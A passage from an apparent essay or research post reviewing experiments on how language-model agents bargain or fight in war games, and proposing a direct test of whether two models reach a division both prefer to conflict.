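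These experiments also go out of date quickly. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests, and the researchers used a newer Claude model to classify the older models' reasoning. They found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best joint outcome, so we can't assume that stronger models will be either more or less cooperative.

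### The missing bargaining experiment

None of these experiments tests the central prediction that two agents will agree on a division both prefer to fighting. Chupilkin's agents couldn't offer each other anything, and in Payne's game one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss. Diplomacy players can negotiate over land, but they have no agreed figures for the odds of winning a war or the losses it would cause, which they would need to work out a bargaining range.

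A fairly simple and more direct test would be to have two models play A and B in the original example of a region worth 100. If the models bargain as the theory predicts, A should get between 50 and 70. Researchers could see which of the two bargaining solutions better describes the models' behaviour by checking whether A's share is closer to 60 or to 50. They could then hide A's strength from B, or let that strength grow each round, and check whether talks fail where the theory predicts they should. Invented names and unusual numbers would make it harder for a model to recite a memorised answer.

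Text-based games can't test some predictions. An experimenter can tell a model that its industry doubles every month or that its rival is ten light-years away, but the model doesn't have to build anything or wait years for a reply.
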